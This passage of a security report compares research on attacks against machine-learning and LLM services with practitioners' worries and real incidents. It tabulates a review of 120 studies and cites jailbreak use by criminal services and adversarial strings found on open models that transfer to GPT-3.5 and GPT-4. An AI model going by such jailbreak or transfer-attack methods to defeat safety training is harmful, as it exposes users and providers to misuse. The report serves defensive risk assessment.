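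*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks on image classifiers worked less well against live cloud services than research papers had suggested. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), review supposedly real attacks and argue that many would not have achieved anything a criminal wanted. They conclude that most applications may not immediately need a model that resists such attacks, because other design choices can reduce the risk. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detection systems, which outsiders normally can't query.

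Criminals who misuse LLMs also seem to prefer simple methods. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of 212 malicious services on underground markets. The sellers had used jailbreak prompts on public LLMs or started from models without restrictions.

Keeping a model's weights secret is not a complete defence, because attacks developed on other models can work on it too. In one experiment that Zhou and colleagues describe, researchers used gradients on open models to find strings of text that defeated a model's safety training. The same strings worked on GPT-3.5 in 86.6% of cases and on GPT-4 in 46.9%, though both models are now old. Some companies don't protect their models at all. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which this was true of 41% of mobile apps with machine-learning models.

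An attacker can also use random trial and error instead of the gradient, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out. A model with a serious weakness may therefore fail against an attacker who has no experience calculating gradients.

The bank should test its fraud model against simple changes in behaviour before it pays for gradient-based tests. The fraudster at Ant International got a payment through on the third try just by changing cards and devices. Gradient-based tests are still useful for finding weaknesses that a patient fraudster could discover by chance.

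### What 120 studies of LLM services cover

The topics researchers choose to study also determine which risks have evidence. Zhou and colleagues at Peking University measured these choices in a review of research on LLM services. They searched four databases for work up to June 2026 and found 2,316 records, 1,487 after removing duplicates. They read 268 studies in full and kept 91, then added 29 by following citations and running extra searches. The final set of 120 has 52 studies of attacks, 18 measurements or benchmarks and 50 studies of defences.

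| Subject | Studies | Share of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour, including jailbreaks and prompt injection | 53 | 44.2% |
| Confidentiality of users' data and training data | 46 | 38.3% |
| Confidentiality of models and applications | 25 | 20.8% |
| Service integrity | 7 | 5.8% |
| Availability and cost | 5 | 4.2% |
| Accountability, such as tracing who produced a text | 5 | 4.2% |

A study can count under several subjects, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last three subjects together account for 16 different studies, or 13.3%. None of the 50 defences deals with attacks that run up a customer's bill. Twenty defences treat the provider as a possible adversary, but only two of the 70 attack and measurement studies examine providers that misreport what they serve.

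The imbalance is probably greater than these figures show. Zhou and colleagues tried to find every study on service integrity and cost, but included only a representative selection of those on model behaviour because there are so many, so the 44.2% is a minimum. The review also undercounts recent work because new papers have few citations and some weren't yet in the databases. It includes 28 studies from 2025, compared with 55 from 2024.

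One researcher classified all 120 studies, and a second independently classified 30 of them. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.71 to 0.94. It was lowest on whether a defence had faced adaptive attacks, so the counts on that point are the least certain.

Researchers tested defences on commercial services less than half as often as they tested attacks. This is partly because anyone with an account can attack a commercial service, but only the provider can install most of the defences. As a result, customers have little evidence of how those defences perform in use.

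The review leaves out classical models. The closest equivalent is by Apruzzese and colleagues, who examined 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks and 63% used images. A bank whose fraud model consists of decision trees could apply few of those results directly.

### Worries, research and incidents compared

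| Risk | Practitioners' concerns | Research on LLM services | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | The most common top worry in 2020 | Some studies | Two reports from 139 practitioners |
| Manipulated inputs | Top worry of two organisations in 2020 | Part of the largest group of studies | Mostly simple tricks in the phishing study |
| Software and model suppliers | Nobody's top worry in 2020, except for backdoored models | Five studies, no defences | Two malicious LiteLLM releases |
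| Logins, keys and cloud settings | Ordinary security came up more often than attacks on models in 2022 | Mostly outside the review's scope | Leading causes in IBM's survey |
| Inflated bills | Not among the choices in 2020 | Five studies on availability and cost, no defences | Thieves using stolen access to models |

The columns cover different years and kinds of model, so the comparison is only rough. Practitioners who worried about ordinary security seem to have been right. *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, which analyses 32 AI security incidents, also found that many happened because companies had not followed established security and privacy practices. Researchers have less reason to study problems such as default passwords, since the remedy is already known.

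Fear of new attacks may now influence security budgets more than actual breaches do. In a follow-up survey that IBM reports, 85% of organisations planned to spend more on security after learning what the most advanced AI models could do in cyberattacks. Only 64% planned to do so after a breach. The extra spending will do little about the leading causes of breaches in the same study if it goes to defences against unusual attacks while keys and cloud settings remain neglected.

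Incident records are also biased towards harms that customers can detect. *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) reports that nobody had suggested a system for collecting AI security incidents, and proposes a standard format for reports. Even with such a system, a customer could report charges from a stolen key but might see no sign that a provider had substituted a cheaper model or kept a copy of a prompt.
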